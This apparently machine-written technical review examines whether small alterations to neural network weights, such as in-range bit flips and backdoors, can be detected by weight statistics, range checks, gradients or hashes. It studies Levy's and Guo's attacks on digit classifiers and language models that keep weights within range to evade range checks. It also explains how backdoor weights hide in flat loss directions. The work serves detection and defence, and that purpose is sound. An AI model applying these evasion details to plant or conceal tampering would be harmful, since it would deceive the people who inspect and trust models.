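# How Detectable Small Changes to a Neural Network's Weights Are, Judged by Weight Size and by Gradients

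## What an inspector can measure in a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights determine what the network computes, so two networks with the same layout and weights give the same output for the same input. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) reports 25 million weights for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and 8 billion for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Changing a handful of weights can ruin a network or give it a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

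Weight inspection means looking for such alterations in the weights themselves, or in quantities computed with them, before the network misbehaves in use. Alterations that give a weight an absurd value are easy to find, but in-range changes, which leave the weight between the smallest and largest values of the original model or layer, are difficult to find.

### Weights, loss and gradients

Training sets the weights, starting from random values and using a collection of examples and a loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong and low when they are right. A common loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. For a single example, the loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

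The gradient lists how fast the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. If the entry for one weight is 2, then raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Training computes the gradient, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. By the end, the average gradient over the training examples is usually small.

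Unlike the weights, the gradient depends on which inputs go into the loss. Anyone who has the weights and some labelled inputs can compute it long after training has finished, so an inspector can choose the inputs.

### How a computer stores a weight

Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. In the 16-bit format known as FP16, one bit gives the sign, five bits give an exponent and ten bits give a fraction. Apart from special codes for zero, infinity and very small numbers, the value is

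value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent field read as a whole number from 1 to 30, and f is the fraction field read as a whole number from 0 to 1023. The weight 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 and f = 0, and the computer stores it as 0 01110 0000000000.

A bit flip changes one of these sixteen digits, and its effect depends greatly on which one. Guo and colleagues use a weight of 0.5 as their example. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent from 01110 to 11110, raising e from 14 to 30 and the weight to 2^15, or 32768. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the last fraction bit gives 0.5 × (1 + 1/1024), about 0.5005.

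Suppose the weight belongs to a layer whose original weights range from −1 to 1. A range check, which flags any weight outside the smallest and largest original values, catches the flip to 32768 but misses the other fifteen single-bit flips of 0.5, because they all give values from −1 to 1.

In FP16, the top exponent bit is 0 for any number smaller than 2 in size, which includes nearly every weight. Flipping it to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which generally multiplies a number smaller than 1 by 65,536. A number between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or an invalid number. The 32-bit format and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, both have eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Because the resulting values are so extreme, this flip tends to be the easiest alteration to see. Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024), in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision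 Models*, note that in earlier work, flipping this bit did the greatest damage to accuracy more often than flipping any other.

### Statistics of the weights

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists many weight statistics. It is the final report of TrojAI, a United States intelligence research programme on finding backdoors in trained models. The table below applies the main statistics, and the gradient, to one small change, in which a single weight goes from 0.5 to −0.5 in a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights ranging from −1 to 1.

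| Quantity | Formula | Plain reading | Effect of the one sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | min w_i, max w_i | The range of the layer | None |
| Mean | (1/N) Σ w_i | The average weight | Falls by one millionth |
| Histogram | n_k = number of weights in bin k | How many weights have each approximate value | One bin loses a weight, another gains one |
| Norm | √(Σ w_i²) | The overall size of the layer | None |
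| Singular values | W = U Σ Vᵀ; the diagonal entries σ_1, σ_2, … of Σ | How strongly the layer stretches inputs along its principal directions | Each moves by at most 1; the sum of their squares stays the same |
| Weight difference | d = w(suspect) − w(trusted) | What changed, weight by weight | One entry of −1 among 999,999 zeros |
| Gradient on chosen inputs | g_i = ∂L/∂w_i | How strongly the loss responds to each weight | Depends on the curvature of the loss |

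A layer's weights form a matrix W that turns one list of numbers into another, stretching some input directions and shrinking others. The singular values of W are these stretch factors, in order of size. A change that pushes many weights in a coordinated way can raise one singular value noticeably even if no individual weight looks odd, and such a change would not show up in a histogram of the weights. Layers that process images often hold their weights in four-dimensional blocks, which the inspector must flatten into a matrix before computing singular values. Reese and colleagues point out that different ways of flattening give different singular values, while the minimum, mean and histogram of the weights stay the same.

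Averaging makes the sign flip nearly vanish in every row except the weight difference. If the inspector takes the mean over one channel of 1,000 weights instead of the whole layer, the same flip moves it by a thousandth. This is why Reese and colleagues distinguish local statistics, taken over a channel, from global ones, taken over a layer. Local statistics give the inspector many more values to check, so there are more chances that a clean channel looks strange by accident.

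Subtracting one network's weights from another's can mislead an inspector if someone has reordered the neurons inside a layer. Reordering neurons along with their connections does not change what the network computes, but the subtraction then compares weights that no longer correspond and shows differences almost everywhere. The reordering does not change the minimum, maximum, norm, histogram or singular values of each weight matrix.

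### Why gradients can carry evidence

Let w stand for the weights of a trained network, d for a small change to them and g for the gradient before the change. Let H be the curvature matrix, also known as the Hessian: its entry H_ij is the rate at which the gradient of weight i changes when weight j changes. Expanding the loss L around w gives

L(w + d) − L(w) ≈ g·d + ½ d·H·d

where g·d is the sum of each gradient entry times the corresponding change. Differentiating the same expansion gives the movement of the gradient:

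g(w + d) − g(w) ≈ H·d

*Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025), a paper on pruning, or removing unneeded weights, traces the use of the first formula to LeCun and colleagues in 1989. People who prune networks want changes that don't affect the loss, which are the same changes an inspector will have trouble detecting.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is ½(100a² + 0.01b²), which has its minimum at a = b = 0, where the gradient is zero. Moving a from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 and changes the gradient by 10. Moving b by the same amount instead raises the loss by 0.00005 and changes the gradient by 0.001. The norm of the weight difference is 0.1 in both cases, but the change in the gradient is ten thousand times larger for a than for b.

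Gradients also respond to smaller weight changes than the loss does. From a point where the gradient is zero, a step of length c along a direction with curvature λ changes the loss by ½λc² and the gradient by λc. Halving the step therefore reduces the change in the loss to a quarter, but the change in the gradient only to a half.

The second formula is accurate enough for researchers to use in measurements. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) shift the weights a small distance along a direction v and the same distance in the opposite direction, compute the gradient at both points, and divide the difference by the distance between them. The result is H·v, which they obtained with two gradient computations for open language models with up to 100 billion weights. A typical error is of order 10^−5 with 32-bit arithmetic and 10^−2 with bfloat16,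 so rounding can hide a faint trace if the inspector computes the gradient in bfloat16.

Both formulas have limits. *VisionMX* (2026), which uses the same expansion to study the effects of rounding weights to fewer bits, cautions that training does not guarantee a gradient of exactly zero and that large changes can invalidate the approximation. The expansion is useless for a weight that jumps from 0.5 to 32768. Whether it is adequate for an in-range sign flip depends on how quickly the curvature changes over that distance. The inspector also sees only the gradient after the alteration, g + H·d, and can isolate H·d only by knowing g or having good reason to think it is small.

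The greatest obstacle to detecting a small change is that the loss is nearly flat in most directions of weight space. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, trained recurrent networks of 64 units on a memory task. Each network had more than 4,000 weights, but by a standard measure only about 23 directions carried most of the curvature. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) found the same pattern in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, where the largest curvature was about 217 and most of the others were near zero. A small change along the flat directions has a negligible effect on both the loss and the gradient.

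However, flatness depends on the inputs used to measure it. Huang and colleagues moved networks a long way through flat directions, correcting small drifts as they went, and kept the error on the memory task below 0.01 throughout. The resulting networks solved the task by different internal means. When the researchers lengthened the memory periods or disturbed the internal state, some of these networks also behaved differently from the originals.

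A backdoor can use a weight that has no effect on ordinary inputs. Many networks use neurons that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Let a be the output of such a neuron and u the weight on its outgoing connection, so that it contributes u × a to the next layer. The gradient for u is a multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with that contribution. If a is zero on every ordinary input, the gradient for u is also zero, and changing u by any amount leaves the loss and the whole gradient on those inputs unchanged. When a trigger makes a positive, u affects the next layer. If the network then gives the wrong answer, and the inspector computes the loss against the right one, the gradient is typically large.

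Experiments on trained backdoors partly support this picture. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a toy model trained on clean data and then trained again to add a backdoor. The researchers subtracted the first set of weights from the second and found that the difference lay mostly in flat directions of the loss, though they caution that larger models may behave differently. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) seems to conflict with this, reporting that the loss surface of a backdoored model is much sharper than that of a benign one. The inputs probably explain part of the disagreement, since that comparison used the training samples, including poisoned ones, and the network had to fit clean and poisoned samples at once. They don't explain all of it, because *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks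 and defences, measured a largest curvature of 176.2 on clean images for a model with a backdoor known as WaNet, and called that landscape very sharp. Some backdoors evidently disturb how the network handles ordinary inputs, and an inspector with only clean data might detect those.

An inspector can also measure the curvature of the loss with respect to the input rather than the weights. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) argues that if a small trigger changes the loss a great deal, the loss must be very steep or very curved along the trigger pattern, and predicts new spikes in the input curvature of poisoned models. But the inspector still has to evaluate the network near the relevant inputs, and normally does not know the trigger.

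### Three levels of access

How much any of these measurements reveals depends on what the inspector has to compare the suspect with.

An inspector who has a trusted copy, a version of the model known to be unaltered, can find every changed weight, whatever its size, by subtracting one model's weights from the other's. If the two models should be identical, the inspector can compare cryptographic hashes instead. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 256 bits in the common SHA-256 standard, and changing one bit of the file in practice always changes the string. Someone who has the original hash from a reliable source can recompute it for the suspect file and check whether the two match. This test detects both the jump to 32768 and the sign flip that left the range and the norm unchanged.

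Hashing proves only that a file matches the original, so it doesn't help if the original already contained a backdoor or if nobody published a hash. Hashing the file also can't detect changes made after the weights are loaded into memory. Guo and colleagues describe hardware faults in which heavy activity in one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. The running network then has different weights, although the file on disk still matches its hash. Operators can detect such changes by also running checksums on the weights in memory.

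A looser kind of trusted copy is the base model that someone fine-tuned, or trained further for a new purpose, to produce the suspect. Fine-tuning changes almost every weight for legitimate reasons, so the inspector must find something suspicious within the weight difference. Reese and colleagues still report that having a single known source model made the problem significantly easier. Models that their teams trained from scratch had ended up in different regions of weight space, with no common starting point to subtract.

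At the middle level of access, the inspector has a population of similar clean models for comparison. The inspector cannot tell which weights changed, but can check whether the suspect model's statistics fall within the range of the clean models. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to the sizes of the weights in 12 open language models from seven families. For the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of these models, the curve's typical shape parameter was between 1.186 and 1.204 in every model. Widespread distortion of those layers would stand out against such a narrow range.

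A few altered weights would have little effect on Ding's fit, because the procedure first discards the largest and smallest tenth of the weights to limit the influence of isolated outliers. An ordinary histogram can also miss small changes in its crowded middle bins. If a bin holds about 10,000 weights in a clean model, and the count varies between models as independent draws would, it typically varies by about 100, so three extra weights would be undetectable. Changes are easier to detect at the edges, where even one weight is suspicious in a bin that is empty in every clean model. A change that keeps weights between the original minimum and maximum avoids the empty bins outside that range. An unusual statistic does not prove tampering either. Ding's screen flagged early layers in a Qwen model, but closer inspection traced much of the anomaly to internal channels whose weights were all unusually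 small.

At the lowest level of access, the inspector has only the suspect network. A proper range check is impossible because it needs the original minimum and maximum weights, although a value of 32768 among weights smaller than 1 looks wrong even without them. The inspector can still compare one layer or channel with its neighbours and compute gradients on whatever inputs they can collect.

### Stealth and error rates

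A claim that an alteration is undetectable means little unless the test is specified, because a change that leaves the weights looking normal can still be obvious in the network's behaviour. Levy and colleagues reduced two image classifiers to roughly chance accuracy while keeping every weight within its original range. A range check would miss this change, though a short accuracy test would reveal it. A backdoored network, by contrast, does well on ordinary tests, so without the trigger, any evidence has to come from the weights or the gradients.

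Most detectors give each model a score, and the inspector picks a threshold above which to raise an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models whose scores exceed the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more altered models but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of altered models caught against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a random altered model scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

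For instance, a detector might score three altered models at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The altered model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one altered and one clean model, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a threshold of 0.45, the detector catches two of the three altered models and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones.

Reese and colleagues recount that the TrojAI programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. The detectors were already fairly good at telling the two groups apart, but teams spent much of their effort adjusting how confident their scores were, and some clipped the scores to avoid the worst penalties. The programme later adopted AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, not on how confident they are.

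An AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but whether the detector is usable depends on the threshold chosen. In a repository of 10,000 models, 10 of them altered, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 100 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten altered models, more than nine in ten of its alarms are wrong. An AUC also covers only the alterations included in the test. An adaptive attacker, someone who alters a model knowing which test the inspector will run, can choose changes that the test scores as clean, and a high AUC against older alterations does not show how often that will succeed.

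## Bit flips kept within the original range in two image classifiers

The simplest adaptive attacker expects a range check, and so keeps every altered weight between the network's original minimum and maximum. In November 2024, Levy and colleagues tested whether such an attacker could still disable a network, using two classifiers of handwritten digits. They called the constraint "weight-stealth". Ten months later, Guo and colleagues applied a similar limit to language models, layer by layer, without citing the earlier experiments.

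### Weight times gradient

A network has too many bits to test every flip, so Levy and colleagues estimate each flip's effect from the gradient. They start from the chain rule, by which the effect of a bit b on the loss equals the effect of its weight on the loss multiplied by the effect of the bit on that weight.

∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂w) × (∂w/∂b)

The first factor is the ordinary gradient. For the second, they pretend that the bit can vary smoothly between 0 and 1. In the 32-bit format the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, so the weight is proportional to 2^(128b) and its derivative is ln(2) × 128 × w, or about 89w. The factor of 89 is the same for every weight. Ranking the top exponent bits by their estimated effect therefore means ranking the weights by

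|w × ∂L/∂w|

This score depends on weight size because flipping an exponent bit multiplies the weight by some factor, and the same factor changes a large weight more than a small one. In an integer format, flipping a given bit changes every weight by the same amount, so *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), which introduced the gradient-based search for integer weights, could rank bits without regard to weight size.

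Multiplying a weight of 0.5 by its gradient of 0.1 gives a score of 0.05, and multiplying a weight of 0.01 by its gradient of 2 gives 0.02. Selecting by magnitude would choose the first weight, and selecting by gradient would choose the second. Selecting by score would choose the first, but if the second weight's gradient were 6, its score would be 0.06 and it would be chosen instead. An inspector who suspects selection by score therefore can't search only the largest weights or only those with the largest gradients.

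Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, which to first order changes the loss by −w × ∂L/∂w. A high score therefore also marks a weight that the network relies on, at least for the images used to compute the gradient.

The score can't forecast the damage from flipping the top exponent bit. The formula predicts that a weight w will change by 89w, but the flip multiplies it by 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38. The formula is more accurate for the lower exponent bits, whose flips can keep the weight in range. It gives 0.69w for a flip that doubles the weight, where the true change is w, and 2.8w for a flip that multiplies the weight by 16, where the true change is 15w. Levy and colleagues use the score only to rank flips, then test the chosen ones by running the network.

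### The price of staying in range

Both networks classified images from MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits in ten classes. One was a pretrained VGG, a large image classifier that the paper calls VGG-16 in some places and VGG-19 in others. The researchers adapted it to the digits and fine-tuned it to a validation accuracy of 98.71%. The other was a simple network with about 50,000 weights, which they trained for one pass through the data.

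They repeated each attack 15 times, computing the gradients on a different random batch of 128 validation images each time, and measured the damage on the whole validation set as the relative accuracy drop:

RAD = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Random guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so a VGG whose accuracy falls to that level has a relative accuracy drop of about 0.90. The table gives the means over the 15 runs.

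| Network and choice of bits | 1 flip | 15 flips | 35 flips | 70 flips | 140 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, random top exponent bits | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| VGG, top exponent bits with the highest scores | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| VGG, in-range flips | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Small network, random top exponent bits | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
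| Small network, top exponent bits with the highest scores | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Small network, in-range flips | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

One unconstrained bit flip cut the VGG's accuracy from 98.71% to roughly 18%. One in-range flip had no measurable effect, 15 lowered accuracy to about 80%, and 35 lowered it to about 70%. It took 70 in-range flips to match the damage of the single unconstrained flip, and 140 lowered accuracy to about 12%.

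Floating-point arithmetic explains most of the difference. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) calculates that flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0 at the lowest, multiplies or divides a weight by 2^(2^j), while flips in the fraction have a bounded effect. Consider a 32-bit weight of 0.01 in a network whose weights range from −0.2 to 0.2. Flipping the top exponent bit gives about 3.4 × 10^36. The largest change that stays in range comes from flipping exponent bit 2, which multiplies the weight by 16 to give 0.16. A sign flip changes the weight by 0.02, and no flip in the fraction changes it by more than 0.004. Changes this small have to accumulate before the network fails. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) had already found that single flips outside the exponent mostly do little harm. It also found that, within the exponent, only flips from 0 to 1 caused serious damage, because a flip from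 1 to 0 can only shrink the weight.

The factor of seventy shouldn't be generalized, because it comes from one network on an easy task. In a comparison on Llama 3 8B by Guo and colleagues, an older search method needed seven in-range flips, compared with three without the limit. The table also omits the effect of 140 random in-range flips. Its random flips all hit the top exponent bit, so they generally push weights out of the range. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage comes from using the score to choose flips and how much from the number of flips.

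### The blind spot of a range check

A range check cannot detect these flips if the inspector and the attacker use the same range, because the attacker keeps every weight inside it. If the inspector scores each model by the number of weights outside the range, every clean copy and every altered model scores zero, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5. No experiment is needed to establish this. Levy and colleagues describe their range as the original minimum-maximum range of the weights, but do not make clear whether one range covers the whole model or each layer has its own. If one range covers the whole model, checking each layer against its own limits might catch some of the flips.

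The original range is often a loose limit, because a single extreme weight can widen it. In eight language models, Ding compared the largest weight in each block of layers with the 99th percentile, the size that only 1% of weights exceed. The largest weight in a typical block was 6.6 to 27.7 times the 99th percentile, depending on the model, and in one block of OLMo-1-7B it was 107 times. In a typical block of any of these models, 99% of the weights could therefore grow sixfold and stay within the original range. An inspector who set the limit at the 99th percentile instead would flag 1% of the weights even in an unaltered model.

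A range check is still worth running because it requires little computation and no data, and it removes the attacker's best option, a single flip that wrecks the network. An attacker who has to flip bits through hardware faults may find seventy specific flips much harder than one.

Limits on neuron outputs have the same weakness as limits on weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that faults almost always went undetected when they stayed inside the permitted output range. *SANAI* (2026), in its survey of defences that detect bit flips, lists signature checks (a kind of checksum) and hardware monitoring during use, neither of which depends on whether a weight looks normal.

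### How far 140 changes can move a distribution

Levy and colleagues write that their method remains unobtrusive "by preserving the overall weight distribution", and that this avoids anomalies in the histogram. They did not test this with a detector. Keeping weights within their original range does not guarantee that the distribution is preserved, since an attacker could set every weight in a network to the original maximum and the histogram would become a single spike. If the distribution is preserved, it is because few weights change, and a short derivation gives the limit on how much those changes can alter it.

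Let F(x) be the share of the n weights that are no larger than x. This is the cumulative distribution of the weights, which climbs from 0 to 1 as x passes from the smallest to the largest. Changing one weight can add or remove at most one weight from the count at any x, so it moves F(x) by at most 1/n. Changing k weights moves it by at most k/n, wherever the weights start and wherever they end up:

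max over x of |F_altered(x) − F_original(x)| ≤ k/n

If four weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, changing 0.3 to −0.3 raises F, the fraction of weights at or below a given value, by a quarter everywhere from −0.3 up to 0.3. This equals k/n, the most that F can change at any value when k of n weights change. For 140 changes among 50,000 weights, the limit is 0.0028.

The standard test for such a difference is the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. As NIST's *KOLMOGOROV SMIRNOV TWO SAMPLE*, a manual page from the American standards institute, defines it, the statistic D is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples, and the test rejects the hypothesis of a common distribution if D exceeds a critical value. For two large samples of n values each, the critical value at the 5% level is about

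1.358 × √(2/n)

At n = 50,000 this is 0.0086, three times the largest gap that 140 changes can produce. Reaching it would take at least about 430 changes (0.0086 × 50,000), and that many would be enough only if they all moved weights in the same direction past the same point. Sign flips tend to cancel, because turning a positive weight negative raises F around zero and turning a negative weight positive lowers it.

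The number of changes needed to trigger the test grows with the square root of the number of weights n, as 1.92√n. A network of 100 million weights, the same order of size as a standard VGG-16, would need about 19,200 changes. Testing each layer separately makes detection more likely. In a layer of 5,000 weights the number falls to 136, so 140 flips concentrated there could be just enough to trigger the test if they all moved weights in the same direction.

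The critical value assumes that the two samples are random and independent of each other, as *Efficient exact calculation of p-values...* (Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev, 2026) states, but this assumption does not hold for weights. If the inspector compares the suspect network with its own original, the samples are not independent, since all but 140 of the 50,000 weights are identical. The threshold of 0.0086 is then irrelevant, because an unaltered copy would give a D of exactly zero and any positive value proves a change. But an inspector who has the original can subtract the weights and does not need the test.

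The more realistic comparison is with a separately trained clean network. Even if the two networks are independent of each other, the weights within each are not independent draws from a common distribution, because training adjusts them together and different parts of a network end up with differently shaped distributions. Ding found clear differences between the feed-forward layers and some attention layers of the same language models. D between two clean networks can easily exceed 0.0086 because their training runs differed, so an inspector who used the textbook threshold would raise false alarms. An inspector can avoid this by measuring D between many pairs of clean networks and setting the threshold from those values. If that threshold is higher than 0.0086, as seems likely, 140 changes are even harder to find than the calculation suggests. The k/n limit holds whether or not the weights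 are independent.

The derivation does not rule out detection by other distribution tests. Dimitrova and colleagues note that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is typically more sensitive near the centre of a distribution than in the tails, and in-range flips that multiply small weights would land in the tails. Suppose that the 50,000 weights follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 135 of them would lie more than 0.15 from zero, and in independent draws that count would typically vary by about 12. If all 140 flips pushed weights beyond 0.15, the count would double to about 275, far outside the usual variation, while D would still be no more than 0.0028. A version of the test that divides each gap by its expected spread would pick up some of this. Levy and colleagues do not report the altered weights' new values, so we can't tell from the paper whether counting the weights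 in the tails would have detected the changes.

Such a count needs to be compared with clean networks rather than with a formula, because the normal curve is only a convenient assumption here. *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) applied several tests to the weights of two clean networks, one of them a VGG, and concluded that they do not follow a normal distribution.

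Distribution tests can detect changes that are spread across enough weights. *RIGA* (2019) reports that an earlier scheme for watermarking, in which the developer trains a mark of ownership into a layer's weights, visibly changed the distribution of those weights. When training moves every weight in a layer, k equals n, so the limit of k/n is 1 and does not restrict how much the distribution can change.

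### Stealth argued from averages and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests

*Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, July 2026) shows how easy it is to read too much into such tests. It describes GradLock, malicious training code that stores private training images in a classifier's weights. By default, GradLock fixes about 49% of the weights in one layer, so the edit is not small. Kim and colleagues trained ten clean and ten altered networks on each of three image collections and compared the weights to argue that the alteration is hard to detect statistically.

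| Image collection | Mean weight, clean and altered | Standard deviation, clean and altered | D between clean and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.033 and 0.049 | 0.221 and 0.237 | 0.043 |
| Imagenette (objects) | 0.002 and −0.003 | 0.214 and 0.106 | 0.158 |
| CelebA (faces) | −0.017 and −0.019 | 0.201 and 0.221 | 0.035 |

Kim and colleagues call the values of D relatively low and conclude that the test does not easily distinguish the two groups. They give no sample size and no p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from one distribution. A value of D can't be called low without the sample size. Under the textbook assumptions, 0.035 is significant at the 5% level once each sample has about 3,000 weights, and 0.158 once each has about 150. The altered layer is much larger. By default it has room for about 146 images of 64 by 64 pixels,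 which takes about 600,000 weights even at one number per pixel. With samples of that size, the critical value is about 0.0025. Taken at face value, all three results would be grounds to reject the claim that the distributions are the same.

These values of D are hard to interpret too, because D between separately trained clean networks is missing and may also be 0.04. Ten clean networks form 45 pairs. If those pairs typically gave values around 0.04, the altered MNIST and CelebA networks would be hard to tell from clean ones by this test, while Imagenette at 0.158 would probably stand out.

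The altered Imagenette networks also differ from the clean ones in a simpler way, because the standard deviation of their weights fell by half. The mean barely changed, since a distribution can narrow without its centre moving. Kim and colleagues also measured how far each group's weights lie from a normal curve, and found nearly the same distance for clean and altered Imagenette networks, 0.028 and 0.031. Distances this small make sense only if they first rescaled the weights to a common spread, which would hide the drop in standard deviation. Two distributions can also be equally far from a normal curve and still differ from each other.

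Evidence of this kind can show only that one statistic, with a stated threshold, fails to separate a set of altered models from a set of clean ones, not that the alteration is undetectable. Kim and colleagues concede that a more rigorous analysis of the weight distribution might flag their models. They add that building an automatic detector takes a large and varied collection of clean and altered models, which someone downloading a single model rarely has.

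### Gradients after a flip

Unconstrained flips in the digit classifiers also left a trace in the gradients. Once Levy and colleagues had flipped the top exponent bits, the gradients of the other weights became zero. For these flips, they therefore dropped the rounds used in *Bit-Flip Attack*, which recomputes the gradients after each round of its search. They mention the zero gradients in one sentence, without measurements or an explanation.

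The extreme signal that such a flip creates is probably part of the cause. According to *Terminal Brain Damage*, a corrupted weight can make one neuron's output so large that it overrides all the others. If that output is 10^36, any neuron in the next layer that receives it through a negative weight falls far below its threshold and outputs zero, whatever the image shows. The weights leading into and out of that neuron then have a gradient of zero, as they do for a backdoor neuron that outputs zero on ordinary inputs.

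But this can't account for every weight. For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to each class's score is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the damaged network answers "3" with certainty for every image, these gradients are all zero for an image of a 3. For an image of a 7, they are +1 for the score of class 3 and −1 for the score of class 7, and backpropagation carries them through neurons that are still active, multiplying them by some very large numbers. The weight gradients would probably be a mixture of zero, enormous and invalid values, depending on where the flip occurred and how the software handles overflow.

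Faults in other settings can make gradients explode instead of vanish. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected bit errors into a language model's calculations during training. The gradient norm stayed near 2 in most runs, but in some it jumped to infinity when the error occurred in the gradient calculation itself. These errors affected intermediate results rather than stored weights, so they are only loosely comparable to flipped weights. Still, a check that looks only for vanished gradients could miss a damaged network whose gradients have exploded.

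For large exponent flips, the gradient adds little to a range check, which catches a weight of 10^36 without labelled images or any computation of the loss. The gradient would be more useful for in-range flips, which a range check cannot detect, but Levy and colleagues did not measure it for those flips.

Their results contain indirect evidence that the gradient does not vanish. They applied 70 in-range flips to the VGG in different numbers of rounds, computing fresh gradients in each. The relative accuracy drop was only 0.08 when they chose all 70 at once, 0.35 with two rounds of 35, and 0.84 with ten rounds of seven. If the first seven flips had reduced the other gradients to zero, the later rounds could not have used them to choose more flips. Guo and colleagues saw a similar contrast in the language model Qwen-1.8B with 32-bit weights, where an unconstrained search stopped with a numerical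 error after four flips, while an in-range search continued to 13 flips and reduced the accuracy to 1%.

Gradients that remain usable for choosing further flips may look abnormal to an inspector. A VGG at 12% accuracy gets most digits wrong, and for each confident mistake the gradient at the class scores has entries near +1 and −1, where a well-trained network mostly has values near zero. Its gradients on labelled images should therefore be unusually large, although an inspector with labelled images could find the problem more simply by counting the mistakes.

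The informative case is at the other end of the table, where a single in-range flip causes a relative accuracy drop of 0.00 and so can't be detected from accuracy. The flip changes the gradient by H·d, which may be substantial or negligible depending on the curvature at that weight. Finding out would require measuring the gradient on a fixed set of images before and after each flip, and on separately trained clean networks to show how much it varies without tampering.

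## A single in-range bit flip in large language models

The digit classifiers stayed fairly accurate until dozens of in-range flips had accumulated. Language models have far more weights but were more fragile. In September 2025, Guo and colleagues reported that a single in-range flip could break each of the seven open models they tried.

### The layer-wise limit and the score

Guo and colleagues set the limit layer by layer. If flipping bit b changes a weight w_i by Δw_i,b, they allow the flip only if

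w_min ≤ w_i + Δw_i,b ≤ w_max

where w_min and w_max are the smallest and largest original weights in the same layer. A range check therefore misses the altered weight even if the inspector gives every layer its own limits.

They rank weights by a quantity called ImpactScore, the absolute gradient times the largest change that one allowed flip can make:

ImpactScore_i = |∂L/∂w_i| × max over allowed b of |Δw_i,b|

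For a weight of 0.5 in a layer whose weights range from −1 to 1, the largest in-range change from a single bit flip is the sign flip to −0.5, which moves the weight by 1. If the gradient is 0.1, the ImpactScore is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. ImpactScore multiplies the gradient by the actual change in the weight, whereas the score for the digit classifiers used the weight itself to approximate the size of that change. ImpactScore still assumes that the loss changes linearly with the weight.

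A small weight can score highly if the weights in its layer span a wide range. In bfloat16, flipping one of the middle exponent bits of 0.005 multiplies it by 256, giving 1.28. That flip is not allowed in a layer whose weights range from −1 to 1, where the largest allowed change is 0.01, from flipping the sign. If the weights range from −2 to 2, the exponent flip is allowed, and the score is more than 120 times higher for the same gradient. A single outlying weight can widen a layer's range that much, and Ding's measurements suggest such outliers are normal in language models. The altered weight would then be among the largest in its layer, but Guo and colleagues do not report the new values.

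### Seven models and two number formats

Guo and colleagues attacked seven models: Qwen2.5-7B, four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They attacked each in bfloat16 and in INT8, which stores a weight as a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a shared scale. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions on 57 subjects, and SST-2, a set of sentences to classify as expressing a positive or negative opinion. They counted an attack as successful if accuracy fell below chance, which is 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2. They measured each accuracy on 100 questions and reported the best of three runs.

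| Weights open to attack | Cases in which one flip sufficed | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, bfloat16 model | 14 of 14 | 0.00 in every case |
| All weights, INT8 model | 14 of 14 | 0.00 in twelve cases, 0.04 and 0.15 in the others |
| Only the 8-bit weights, INT8 model | 11 of 14 | 0.00 to 0.08; the other three cases took 3, 5 and 7 flips |

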